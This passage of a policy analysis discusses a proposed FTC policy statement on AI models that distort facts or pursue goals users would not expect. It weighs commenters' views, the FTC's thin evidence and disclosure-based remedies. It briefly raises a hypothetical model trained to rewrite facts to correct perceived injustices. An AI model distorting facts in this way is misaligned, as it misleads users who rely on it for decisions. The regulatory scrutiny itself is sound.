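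Some outside commenters accept part of this case. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues goals they would not expect, but says other parts of the proposal depart from the agency's usual legal framework. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FDD, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a matter of consumer protection.

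The FTC has offered little evidence that companies are secretly distorting facts as it describes. Its main example is a hypothetical company that "could be tempted" to train a model to correct what it sees as historical injustices in the facts. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) points out that an enforcement case the FTC cites was more traditional, involving a company's claim that its chatbot could replace human customer service staff.

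Disclosure reduces the risk that officials will decide what is true, because the FTC can compare what a company said about its model with how the company trained it. The risk returns if a company has said only that its model is accurate, because someone must then decide whether a disputed answer was accurate. Agencies buying AI could limit it by testing models on questions with settled answers, such as the 2020 poverty rate, and by checking whether models are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong.
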